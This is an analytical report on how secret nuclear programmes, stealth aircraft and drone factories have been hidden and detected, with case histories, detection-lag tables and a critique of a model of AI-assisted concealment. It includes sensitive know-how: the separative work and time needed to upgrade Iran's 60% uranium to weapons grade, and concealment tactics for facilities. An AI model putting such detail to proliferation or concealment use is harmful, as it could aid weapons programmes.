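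Libya depended on suppliers for nearly everything, so a source among the suppliers could reveal almost the whole programme. The Swiss authorities later arrested the agents for illegal exports, which caused a diplomatic dispute. The government then dropped the case and destroyed the files.

Analysts now look for such networks in customs records and company registers, without relying on a spy. They link firms that share addresses, directors or customers, then check whether a firm with no obvious need for a product has been buying it. Centrifuge makers need a few unusual goods, including very strong maraging steel, ring magnets and frequency converters, so analysts watch purchases of these especially closely.

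NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project with the research group C4ADS that used machine learning to sort public trade data. The software picked out 50 new leads for people to review from more than four million records. The project found about twice as many potentially risky firms as earlier manual searches, and the US government later added at least ten of the firms it identified to an export control list. This is good evidence that the method finds real suspects, but it does not show how many of the other leads were false. Public trade data is also patchy in some regions, and smugglers forge their paperwork. The method works least well against a state that makes the parts itself.

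### The Syrian reactor

Syria built a plutonium reactor, the kind of plant that the National Research Council had judged practically impossible to hide. Construction began around 2001 near Al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. The builders put up false walls and a roof to make the reactor look like an ordinary square building. They laid pipes to the nearby Euphrates instead of building a cooling tower.

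American analysts found the building at Al-Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs from inside, showing a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September, when it was probably close to starting up. The reactor had stayed hidden for about six years because it had never run and so gave off no heat for satellites to detect. The National Research Council's judgement may still be right for a working reactor.

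The error of 2003 influenced the American response. US intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for separating the plutonium. President George W. Bush later wrote that this was why he refused Israel's request to bomb it.

Syria cleared the wreckage and built over the site before letting inspectors visit in June 2008. The inspectors' swipe samples still contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. The IAEA rejected that explanation and concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Samples that inspectors took at a connected site in 2024 also contained uranium particles.

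### North Korea's enrichment plants

North Korea expelled its last inspectors in April 2009. That September it announced that it had succeeded in enriching uranium, but outsiders did not know where or on what scale. They found out the following year because North Korea showed its enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes him seeing more than a thousand centrifuges from an observation window on 12 November. He had expected a few small cascades at most.

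The chief engineer told Hecker that there were 2,000 centrifuges with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Hecker calculated that they could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. The two halls were each about 50 metres long and 12 to 15 metres wide, so the centrifuges took up no more than 1,500 square metres. At the National Academies' figure of 30 watts per machine, they would need about 60 kilowatts.

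The building was in the middle of the country's best-known nuclear site, and Hecker had been inside it in February 2008, when it was a disused fuel workshop. Workers gutted it and installed the centrifuges in 19 months. The main change visible from above was a blue roof. Hecker thought a second plant of equal or greater size could easily exist elsewhere. Independent researchers publicly identified one at Kangson, near Pyongyang, in 2018, about 15 years after its construction.

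Analysts spotted the next plant much sooner because they knew what to look for. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the work from the first foundation holes in December 2024. By June 2025 the IAEA had noticed that the new building resembled Kangson. It measures about 120 by 48 metres, compared with 115 by 52 at Kangson, and has similar power and cooling equipment. CSIS warned against treating the resemblance as proof, because American officials had once suspected that an underground complex at Kumchang-ni was a nuclear site, and a 1999 inspection did not confirm it.

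Photographs of Kim Jong-un visiting an enrichment plant in June 2026 settled most of the doubt. The IAEA matched them to satellite images taken before the roof went on and concluded that the two-storey building could hold up to 28 cascades, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). If these are as large as the ones Hecker saw, the plant has room for about 9,300 centrifuges and could produce almost 190 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for seven bombs. Actual output could be quite different, since the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges were inside or how well they worked (Financial News, 2026).

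North Korea has revealed enrichment halls three times, in 2010, 2024 and 2026, as PBS's *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* reports. Outsiders already suspected the last two sites, but they saw the centrifuges only when the government wanted to display them, and they saw only what it chose to show.

Building work at known sites no longer stays secret for long. In mid-September 2026, North Korea began to extend the original Yongbyon plant. The specialist news service NK Pro reported the work that month, and the IAEA confirmed it in November (Zwirko, 2026, *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*). The agency also believes a new annex at Kangson has been operating since January.

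The evidence for a site at Kusong, in the north-west, is much weaker. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists it with Yongbyon and Kangson as a place where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said the same in parliament in March 2026. The United States accused him of leaking its intelligence and partly suspended intelligence sharing with Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kusong comes into spotlight* (2026).

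The minister's staff replied that he had relied on public sources. One was a 2016 report in which an unnamed official described an aircraft factory that might once have held up to 300 centrifuges. The staff also cited a CSIS study, but CSIS said it had written about explosives tests, not enrichment. The American protest may be better evidence than these sources, because the United States had less reason to object to a guess. Chung had also said in 2025 that North Korea was running four enrichment plants, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

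### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the planned visit, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the other enrichment plants, including Natanz and Fordow, and ended most outside measurement of Iran's nuclear programme.

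The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this more highly enriched uranium and calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. They have not been able to check any of it since, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived, much of it probably in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance. The images could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium.

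Even a small hidden plant could make this stockpile usable in a standard bomb design. If Iran enriched all 440.9 kilograms from 60% to 90% and left 20% uranium-235 in the waste, it would get about 250 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. By the formula for separative work, this would take about 560 SWU, little more than 1% of the work needed to make the same amount from natural uranium. A hall like the one Hecker saw could do it in under four weeks. Real cascades would be less efficient, and turning the gas into metal and building a weapon would take longer, but the enrichment would need very little floor space or power.

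Inspectors do not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, they lost access to the workshops that make them. They have also never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan and, unusually for a facility that Iran has declared, do not know exactly where it is. Diplomats think it is in the tunnels, but Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission in November that it did not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contained nuclear material.

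Access seemed to improve for a while. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, and in November the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. The board then passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. By June, the only declared facility inspectors had been able to enter since then was the Bushehr power station, which uses low-enriched Russian fuel and is of little concern.

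At the IAEA's board meeting in November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Iran has some grounds for concern, since an attacker could use an inspector's report on the uranium's location to choose targets. But Iran had restricted inspections long before anyone bombed it, and the same secrecy would also hide a move towards a weapon.

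With the inspectors shut out, the United States has been trying to find human sources. It offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

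## How early and how accurately secret nuclear programmes were detected

The table below covers 11 secret nuclear programmes. Ten come from a National Academies survey of the American intelligence record, and the other is Syria's. "Confident detection" is the year the United States or international inspectors became sure the programme existed, and the detection lag is measured to that year.

| Programme | Begun | First suspicion | Confident detection | Lag (years) | First weapon or end | Rough workforce | What exposed it |
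|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1945 | 1947 | 2 | 1949 | Hundreds of thousands | Engineer at a supplier |
| Israel | 1955 | 1958 | 1960 | 5 | 1967 | Over 1,000 building Dimona | Contractor's tip, then photographs |
| China | 1955 | By 1958 | 1960 | 5 | 1964 | Tens of thousands | Aerial photographs |
| India | 1964 | 1961 | 1974 | 10 | 1974 | About 75 on the device | The test itself |
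| Pakistan | 1972 | 1974 | 1977 | 5 | Mid-1980s | Thousands | Purchases abroad |
| South Africa | 1974 | By 1976 | 1978 | 4 | About 1980 | About 1,000 in all | Photographs of the test site |
| North Korea (plutonium) | About 1980 | Early 1980s | 1992 | 12 | First test 2006 | Thousands | Satellites, then swipe samples |
| Iraq | About 1982 | Late 1970s | 1991 | 9 | Ended 1991 | Thousands | Defector and post-war inspections |
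| Iran | 1985 | Early 1990s | 2002 | 17 | No known weapon | Not known | Exile group |
| Libya | About 1995 | 1970s | 2003 | 8 | Ended 2003 | Not known | Source among the suppliers |
| Syria | About 2001 | About 2005 | 2007 | 6 | Bombed 2007 | Not known | Photographs from inside |

The median lag is six years, but many of these dates are matters of judgement. India's start date is the hardest to settle. According to Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (2021), Indian scientists began work on a "peaceful" nuclear explosive in 1964 and stopped the same year. They had permission for theoretical work by late 1967 and formally restarted the project in 1972, two years before the test. The lag is therefore ten, seven or two years, depending on which date counts as the start. British analysts had their first suspicions in 1961, before any of these dates. The workforce figures are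 even weaker, because the Soviet figure includes miners and builders while the Indian figure covers only the scientists and engineers who worked on the device.

Changing four of the dates lowers the median only to five years. The alternative dates put the start of India's programme in 1972 and Israel's in 1958, when construction began at Dimona. They also assume that the United States was sure about North Korea by 1989, when it briefed South Korea on a suspected plutonium-separation plant, and about Libya by 2000, when the CIA recruited its source.

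The result depends much more on what counts as detection. The median time to a first suspicion is about two years, counting suspicions that came before the programme as zero. For the seven of the 11 states that built a bomb, the median time until the United States was confident of a finished weapon or device is about 13 years. That figure uses 1990 for Pakistan, when the American president would no longer certify that it had no bomb, and 2006 for North Korea, when it first tested one.

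The lag also depends on which government is looking. The table mostly shows what Washington knew, and other governments could be decades behind. In 1974 West German intelligence told the chancellor that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970, according to the Wilson Center. West German intelligence did not update that figure until 1981.

The National Academies call the American record good because in every known case US intelligence learned of the effort well before the state had a nuclear device. This is fair for most of the cases in the table, though "early" overstates how soon the programmes in Iraq and Iran were detected. But six of the seven states that built a bomb did so two to 14 years after the United States became sure of the programme. Sokolski (2019), writing in the CIA's journal, concludes that a lack of timely intelligence is rarely the reason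 governments fail to act effectively against proliferation.

### How often analysts were right

After detecting a programme, analysts also have to judge how far it has got and what it is for. In an article for the political science website Good Authority, the security researcher Alex Bollfrass summarised several years of archival work on how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence made these judgements during the Cold War. Bollfrass calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies got about half of theirs wrong. Underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, so the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 was a rare kind of mistake.

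The underlying study, outlined in the Belfer Center's *The Half-Lives of Others*, used declassified estimates and concentrated on the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani programmes. The outline confirms that underestimates were more common but does not give the tenfold figure. Bollfrass's later article covers only India and Argentina and makes the more modest claim that clear overestimates were a minority. It also acknowledges that earlier studies found that American forecasts tended to be overestimates.

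Forecasts about India erred in both directions. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, American analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years. They thought it could have about a dozen by 1970, but no such arsenal appeared for another two decades. In 1969 British analysts thought an Indian weapons programme unlikely in the next five years. They promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one. They also said India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice, and they gave no warning before India exploded a device in 1974.

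Another study counted the errors and got a much less lopsided result. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 American forecasts, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. About 80% of the testable forecasts were correct. The percentages in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* imply the following counts:

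| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable forecasts | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 (49%) | 135 (87%) |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Missed programmes or intentions | 4 | 13 |
| Score for always predicting restraint | 58% | 64% |

In the late 1950s, analysts repeatedly expected countries such as Sweden, Canada and Italy to build nuclear weapons. They would have been more accurate if they had always predicted that a country would not build them. By the 1960s they were doing much better than that simple rule, and misses outnumbered false alarms, but by less than two to one.

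The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Bollfrass includes judgements about a country's progress, which analysts can easily underestimate when the work is secret. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* covers only intentions. It seems safe to conclude that underestimates have been more common since about 1960, but the ten-to-one ratio should not be applied to other agencies, periods or technologies.

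### Why bigger programmes were harder to judge

Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex nuclear programmes, and that collecting more information did not seem to make up for this. Outsiders are still likely to notice that something is there when a programme is large, because it has more buildings, purchases and employees.

But analysts can also misjudge what each extra plant makes, how well it runs and whether its output is going to a weapon or a power station. Bollfrass found that agencies were more likely to misjudge programmes that produced nuclear energy. Two years before China's first test, for example, American analysts identified the Chinese enrichment plant at Lanzhou but underestimated its capacity and judged that it would not be operating for another three years. The plant supplied the uranium for the test.

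Size can therefore make a programme easier to detect but its purpose and progress harder to judge. The finding may also arise partly because analysts make more claims about a large programme and so have more chances to be wrong. Only written estimates can be scored, so a small programme that nobody noticed does not count against the agencies.

Agencies judged programmes that relied heavily on imports less accurately, even though foreign purchases leave records. British and American intelligence watched A. Q. Khan's purchases from early on and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. One likely reason is that buying working designs and parts lets a state skip years of development that analysts expect to see.

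Estimates were more accurate where inspections were stricter, even if inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants. Diplomatic commitments also helped, because analysts could learn from what a government refused to sign. India's refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept analysts watching the country. But they also assumed that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which was one reason they failed to foresee the 1974 test.

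More intelligence about what governments intended did not reliably improve the estimates. In many cases the government itself had not decided. Indian Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, for instance, set up a committee in 1985 to study an operational nuclear force, probably to put off the people who wanted one. West German intelligence took such moves as a sign that he wanted such a force himself.

### What verification caught and what it could miss

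Arms-control treaties provide another test of detection, because they give inspectors a legal right to look. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and treaties banning nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. For example, the global network of test-ban sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

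Where the Additional Protocol did not apply, the weaker safeguards missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as research in Yugoslavia and foreign purchases by South Korea. Baker adds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded plant. This slightly overstates the system's record, given Iraq's unfinished attempt in 1990 to make a bomb from safeguarded fuel.

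The strongest verification systems have also had few serious tests. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol. Under the three American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections, the only accusation of serious secret cheating concerned a banned Russian missile. A system that has caught three cheats out of three could still have a poor detection rate, because one that catches only 37% of cheats would catch all three about one time in 20.

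Nuclear safeguards can take a long time to produce a conclusion, even when they have not failed. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished assessing whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both ordinary safeguards and an Additional Protocol in force.

In 2005 the National Academies estimated how much nuclear material a state could hide. They judged that accounting errors alone could conceal enough for several hundred weapons in Russia or the United States, one or two dozen in Britain, France or China, and at most one or two in India, Israel or Pakistan. Official American records leave 2.8 tonnes of the plutonium the country acquired unaccounted for. That is enough for 350 weapons at the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms each, though the gap probably comes from poor measurement and record-keeping.

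Inspectors can narrow such gaps by examining old reactors. Neutrons change the isotope ratios of titanium impurities in a reactor's graphite blocks. These ratios show how many neutrons passed through the graphite, and so roughly how much plutonium the reactor made. The method could be accurate to about 2%. For the 76.4 tonnes of plutonium produced at Hanford, that would still leave an uncertainty of 1.5 tonnes, enough for nearly 200 bombs.

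A hidden centrifuge plant that makes enough new material for ten bombs a year would add 50 bombs' worth to a state's stock in five years. But the National Academies thought it very unlikely that a complete programme, from uranium to finished weapons, would stay hidden over time if the state had made detailed declarations and let inspectors visit suspect sites. They reasoned that such a programme would need a uranium supply and several hundred people as well as the plant. They were much less confident of detecting weapons work by a state that already had hidden material and only needed to assemble the weapons.

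### Programmes that nobody found

All these records leave out programmes that outsiders never discovered, so they make detection look faster and more reliable than it was. If five more states had run nuclear programmes that remain secret today, the median lag for all 16 would be nine and a half years instead of six. The records also leave out recent programmes that have not been discovered yet. One that began in 2015 would not enter the record until 2032 if it took as long to find as Iran's did.

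Estimating how many programmes remain unknown requires the detection rate, which the record can't provide. If outsiders find 90% of programmes, the 11 known ones imply about one unknown programme; if they find half, about 11.

Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear programmes remain unknown. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and a new government may reveal what an old one hid. These are good reasons to doubt that an undiscovered nuclear arsenal exists, although Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. They are less persuasive for abandoned projects or for weapons that are more useful when nobody knows about them.

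Argentina's secret uranium enrichment plant was nearly missing from the record of known cases. Construction began in 1978 near Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British and West German assessments did not mention the plant. A 1985 CIA paper claimed that the agency had known of it since 1981, but earlier American assessments did not mention it either. A former Argentine official said that an American attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything and sent him away without his learning what it was. Outsiders knew of the plant for certain only when Argentina's president announced it in November 1983. Bollfrass thinks it was probably not meant for weapons, but a weapons plant could have stayed hidden in the same way.

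Selection bias can also make intelligence agencies look worse than they are, because parliaments and journalists investigate dramatic failures while correct estimates often stay classified. There is no good way to tell how far this offsets the opposite bias from programmes missing from the record.

### A model of AI-assisted hiding and searching

The historical record may also become a poor guide if AI changes how easy programmes are to hide. David Allison and Stephen Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* simulates a ten-year race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. AI could help a state design centrifuges and replace scarce experts, but it could also help the state's rivals search satellite images and trade records.

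The model gives each side a score. Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50, so detectors begin 30 points ahead. The hiding score P grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g is the growth rate. If G is the hiding score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(κG))

where κ sets how sharply the chance changes with the gap. It is 0.4 for ordinary detection methods. The chance never falls below 10%, however good the hiding becomes.

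Allison and Herzog compare three rates of AI progress. Concealment technology initially doubles about every three years in "Limited AI", every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". Detection improves in steps. With ordinary investment, it gains five points in year three and four in year seven. A "moonshot" adds 12 points in year one and ten in each of years three and six, and raises κ to 0.6.

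States start one secret weapons programme every 20 years on average. In an "opportunism" variant, this rate rises up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead of detection, because more states are tempted to try. The table gives the chance that at least one programme goes undetected within ten years.

| AI progress | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
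|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Investing in detection works well if AI progress is slow or moderate, especially if the investment is made early. In the fastest scenario, it makes little difference unless opportunism is included, because hiding overtakes detection within about two years. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the enabling technology, for example through export controls, or to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The "Limited AI" scenario assumes that models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, a level the best models had clearly passed by late 2026.

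The percentages depend heavily on assumptions, as Allison and Herzog acknowledge when they call the model a way to structure analysis rather than a forecast. The scores have no units and do not come from measurements. The article links the value of κ to the IAEA's target of 90% detection, but when detectors are 30 points ahead, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99%. Nearly all the risk in the "Limited AI" scenario therefore comes after about year five, when the scores draw close. Yet Israel, Iraq, Iran and Syria all hid programmes for years under conditions that were supposedly this good for detectors.

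The rate at which states start programmes is also uncertain. Allison and Herzog support their figure partly by counting secret programmes uncovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found. If the true rate were twice as high, the expected number of undetected programmes would double.

One of the article's sensitivity results appears to be wrong: that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. Under the article's own formula, the chance of escaping detection would fall only from 90% to 85%, which would cut the expected number of undetected programmes by about 6%.

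The growth rates matter most and have the least evidence behind them. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of what AI models can do, not of how well a state can hide a centrifuge plant. A state that uses a model to design a better centrifuge still needs uranium, a building and people who keep quiet. The ceiling on the hiding score is meant to allow for such physical limits, but at 120 it is well above the 82 points that detection reaches after a moonshot.

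## Secret aircraft, drones and military robots, 1975–2026

Aircraft and drones need no uranium, but they have to fly, and outsiders can then see them, photograph them or pick up the wreckage. The United States flew the F-117 stealth fighter for more than seven years before admitting it existed. By then journalists had reported roughly how many there were and where they were based, though nobody had published an accurate picture. Russia's main attack-drone factory became public knowledge within a year of the first equipment arriving. Small drone forces are much easier to hide. In June 2025 Ukraine and Israel each attacked an enemy with drones they had smuggled into its territory. Most drones and robots also have civilian uses, so a state can build much of a military programme openly.

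### The F-117 stealth fighter

Prototypes are the easiest aircraft to hide because there are few of them and they rarely fly. In May 1963 a CIA spy plane, the A-12, crashed in Utah on a test flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When Secrets Crash* (2001) reports that officials told the press the plane was an ordinary F-105 fighter, and told two farmers near the wreck that it had been carrying atomic weapons. Two days later the New York Times ran a front-page story about delays to another very fast aircraft, apparently unaware that the A-12 was already flying.

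The F-117 also began with prototypes. Radar finds an aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up the echo. The manufacturer, Lockheed, designed an aircraft with flat panels angled to scatter the waves away from the radar and a coating to absorb some of them. Two small demonstrators, code-named Have Blue, tested the idea from 1977. The government did not release photographs of them until 1991.

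In December 1978 the air force decided to build a full-sized fighter. The aircraft first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983. The air force bought 59 for a total of $6.56 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). It kept them at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada that had about 3,500 military and civilian staff by 1990. Transport planes delivered the fighters at night, and pilots flew them only after dark. Staff travelled to the base each week on a chartered airliner and could not tell their families where they had been. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes a pilot's wife who learned about the squadron from the television news while sitting next to her husband.

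These precautions came too late to hide the project's existence. The trade newsletter Defense Daily had reported in June 1975 that the air force was developing a small stealth fighter, and in 1976 Aviation Week reported that Lockheed had won the contract for a demonstrator. After further leaks in August 1980, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, publicly confirmed that the United States was working on stealth aircraft. The Reagan administration then refused to discuss the subject, and far less about it appeared in print for several years.

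Accidents brought the aircraft back into the news. On 11 July 1986 an F-117 flew into a hillside near Bakersfield, California, killing the pilot and starting a large brush fire. Armed guards kept even firefighters away from the wreck. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Believed to Have Crashed* quoted a congressional investigator who said the plane was clearly a stealth fighter, and reported that the air force had several dozen of them, probably in Nevada. The air force cleared the site, sifted the soil and scattered pieces of an old F-101 jet for souvenir hunters to find. A television crew collected three bags of debris the day after the guards left.

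After a second fatal crash, the Los Angeles Times (1987) put the F-117 fleet at about 50 aircraft and reported that they flew only at night. When the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 on 10 November 1988, it said Lockheed had delivered 52, according to the Associated Press' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years*, which called the aircraft a "poorly kept secret".

The press knew much less about the design. Most reports called the aircraft the F-19 and expected it to have smooth curves. A best-selling plastic model from 1985 also had smooth curves, and it caused alarm in Congress although it looked nothing like the real aircraft. Even the correct shape would not have revealed how visible the aircraft was to radar. When the air force gave drawings of the F-117 to analysts outside the programme and asked them to estimate this, their answers were far too high.

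The Soviet Union probably knew at least as much as American newspaper readers. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a 1988 CIA memo concluding that the Soviets "likely have a good understanding of U.S. stealth programs". Soviet writers on stealth relied heavily on the Western press, and the British journalist Bill Sweetman accounted for 40% of their references to Western press sources. A state that controls its newspapers would deny its rivals this source.

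Secrecy also made the F-117 less useful. The air force reportedly left it out of the 1986 raid on Libya partly to avoid exposing it. By 1988 the air force wanted to fly the aircraft in daylight so that its pilots could train with other units, and this was the main official reason for acknowledging it. Any state that hides a new weapon faces the same problem, because its forces can't practise with it openly.

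### Russia's drone factory at Alabuga

Russia began using Iranian Shahed attack drones against Ukraine in 2022 and soon arranged to build its own version, the Geran. It chose the Alabuga special economic zone, an industrial park near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,100 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border. Two large buildings, started in 2021 for some other purpose, were already under construction there. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* dates the first visible signs of their conversion to August 2022, when lorries were delivering equipment. Regular production had probably begun by September 2023.

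The White House had publicly identified the buildings by June 2023, so the detection lag was at most ten months, compared with a median of six years for the 11 nuclear programmes. The detection was also timely because it came before regular production, but the sanctions and warnings that followed did not stop the factory.

Russia tried to disguise the drone project. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation* (2024) reports that it was called motorboat manufacturing. Recruiters who mentioned drones talked about the M5, a smaller model that another company made in the same building and advertised for civilian use. Many recruits came from poorer countries, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) finds that they often expected jobs in hotels, services or "modern manufacturing". But a factory that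 needs thousands of workers has to advertise widely, and anyone looking for it can read the advertisements.

Leaked documents were the best source on the plan. The Washington Post obtained internal papers showing that the factory aimed to build 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025 and depended heavily on foreign electronics, the Portland Press Herald reported. Other leaked papers named the company in charge, confirmed the location and showed that Iran had supplied instructions for making circuit boards, according to the Institute for Science and International Security.

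Satellite images could then show whether the plan was going ahead. In one taken on 27 November 2023, snow covers every visible roof in the area except those of the two drone buildings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* attributes the bare roofs to heat from inside, which suggests the factory was running. Later images showed covered walkways linking new buildings to the original pair. The walkways hid people and light equipment, but analysts could also use them to identify which buildings belonged to the factory. In 2025 builders added a concrete structure, 36 metres by 23, and covered it with earth. Armies normally use such structures to store explosives, so this one may hold warheads.

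Wreckage provided evidence of where the drones and their parts came from. In July 2023 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined two drones that had come down in Ukraine and found that Russia had started building its own version. Investigators can use markings on recovered chips to identify the manufacturer and sometimes the distributor. A state that stockpiles drones in peacetime leaves no wreckage, so its factory would probably be harder to investigate than Alabuga.

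By early 2026 the complex had grown from two buildings to as many as 116, with room for about 20,000 workers. CSIS reports output of more than 5,500 drones a month. At that rate, the complex could build the drones originally planned for about two years in less than five weeks. The leaked documents were a good guide to the site and its suppliers, but they gave little indication of how large the complex would become.

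The monthly figure probably includes cheap decoys. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making over 5,000 long-range drones a month, of which 2,700 were real Shaheds. Leaked papers from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, describe a new carbon-fibre plant that could supply bodies for 28,000 more drones a year and raise output by 78% by 2029, according to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026). This implies that Russia currently makes about 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month, which is close to the Ukrainian estimate for real Shaheds. The difference between 3,000 and 5,500 matters a great deal to a country under attack, but CSIS acknowledges that satellite images alone cannot confirm how many drones the factory makes or of what type.

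Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that the Alabuga site grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026 and that builders were clearing another 450 hectares nearby. By September satellites had photographed five new production halls, and Russia reportedly had 6,000 drones in reserve (Zoria, 2026, *Russia built five more halls for the drones it assembles*). Russia is also building about 42,000 square metres of underground workshops, protected from Ukrainian attacks, but satellites recorded the work before the builders could cover it (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga*).

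Russia has largely stopped hiding what the factory is for. Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues (2025) describe the factory's director giving a television interview among rows of finished drones. Air defences and underground halls are more useful than a cover story once an enemy knows where a factory is.

### Ukraine's scattered workshops

Ukraine makes many more drones than Russia makes at Alabuga, at sites that are much harder to find. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry announced plans to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year, or 375,000 a month. Pilots steer these small drones using live video from an onboard camera. The planned monthly purchases are nearly 70 times Alabuga's reported output, though an FPV drone weighs a few kilograms and a Shahed about 200.

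A few people can assemble an FPV drone from a frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a circuit board. A workshop needs little more than tables, soldering irons and mains electricity, so it can fit in a basement or a rented office. Ukraine has spread the work across hundreds of companies, largely because Russia bombs any factory it can find. Russia has satellites, as well as agents inside Ukraine, and has hit some of these workshops, but output has kept growing.

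Dispersal would do less to hide the programme's existence. Suppose a state made 375,000 drones a month in 75 workshops, each with a 2% chance of discovery in any month. The chance that outsiders would find at least one in the first month is

1 − 0.98^75 = 78%

Observers would soon know that the state was making drones, but each site they found would reveal only about 1% of total production. Spreading production out therefore helps a state hide its scale, but a state that wants to hide a small programme completely should use as few sites as possible. Ukraine has no reason to hide its total, because publicising it helps to deter Russia and attract foreign money.

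### The smuggled drones of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers with 117 FPV drones launched from lorries parked near their bases. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The operation, called Spiderweb, took just over 18 months to prepare.

The SBU hid the drones under the roofs of prefabricated cabins fitted with solar panels and batteries to keep the drones charged. SBU head Vasyl Maliuk said that the people who built the drones did not know what they were for, and that those who built the cabins did not know they would hold drones (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Forces News adds that agents bought the vehicles in Russia, and that the SBU secretly checked drivers for links to Russian security services before hiring them without telling them the plan.

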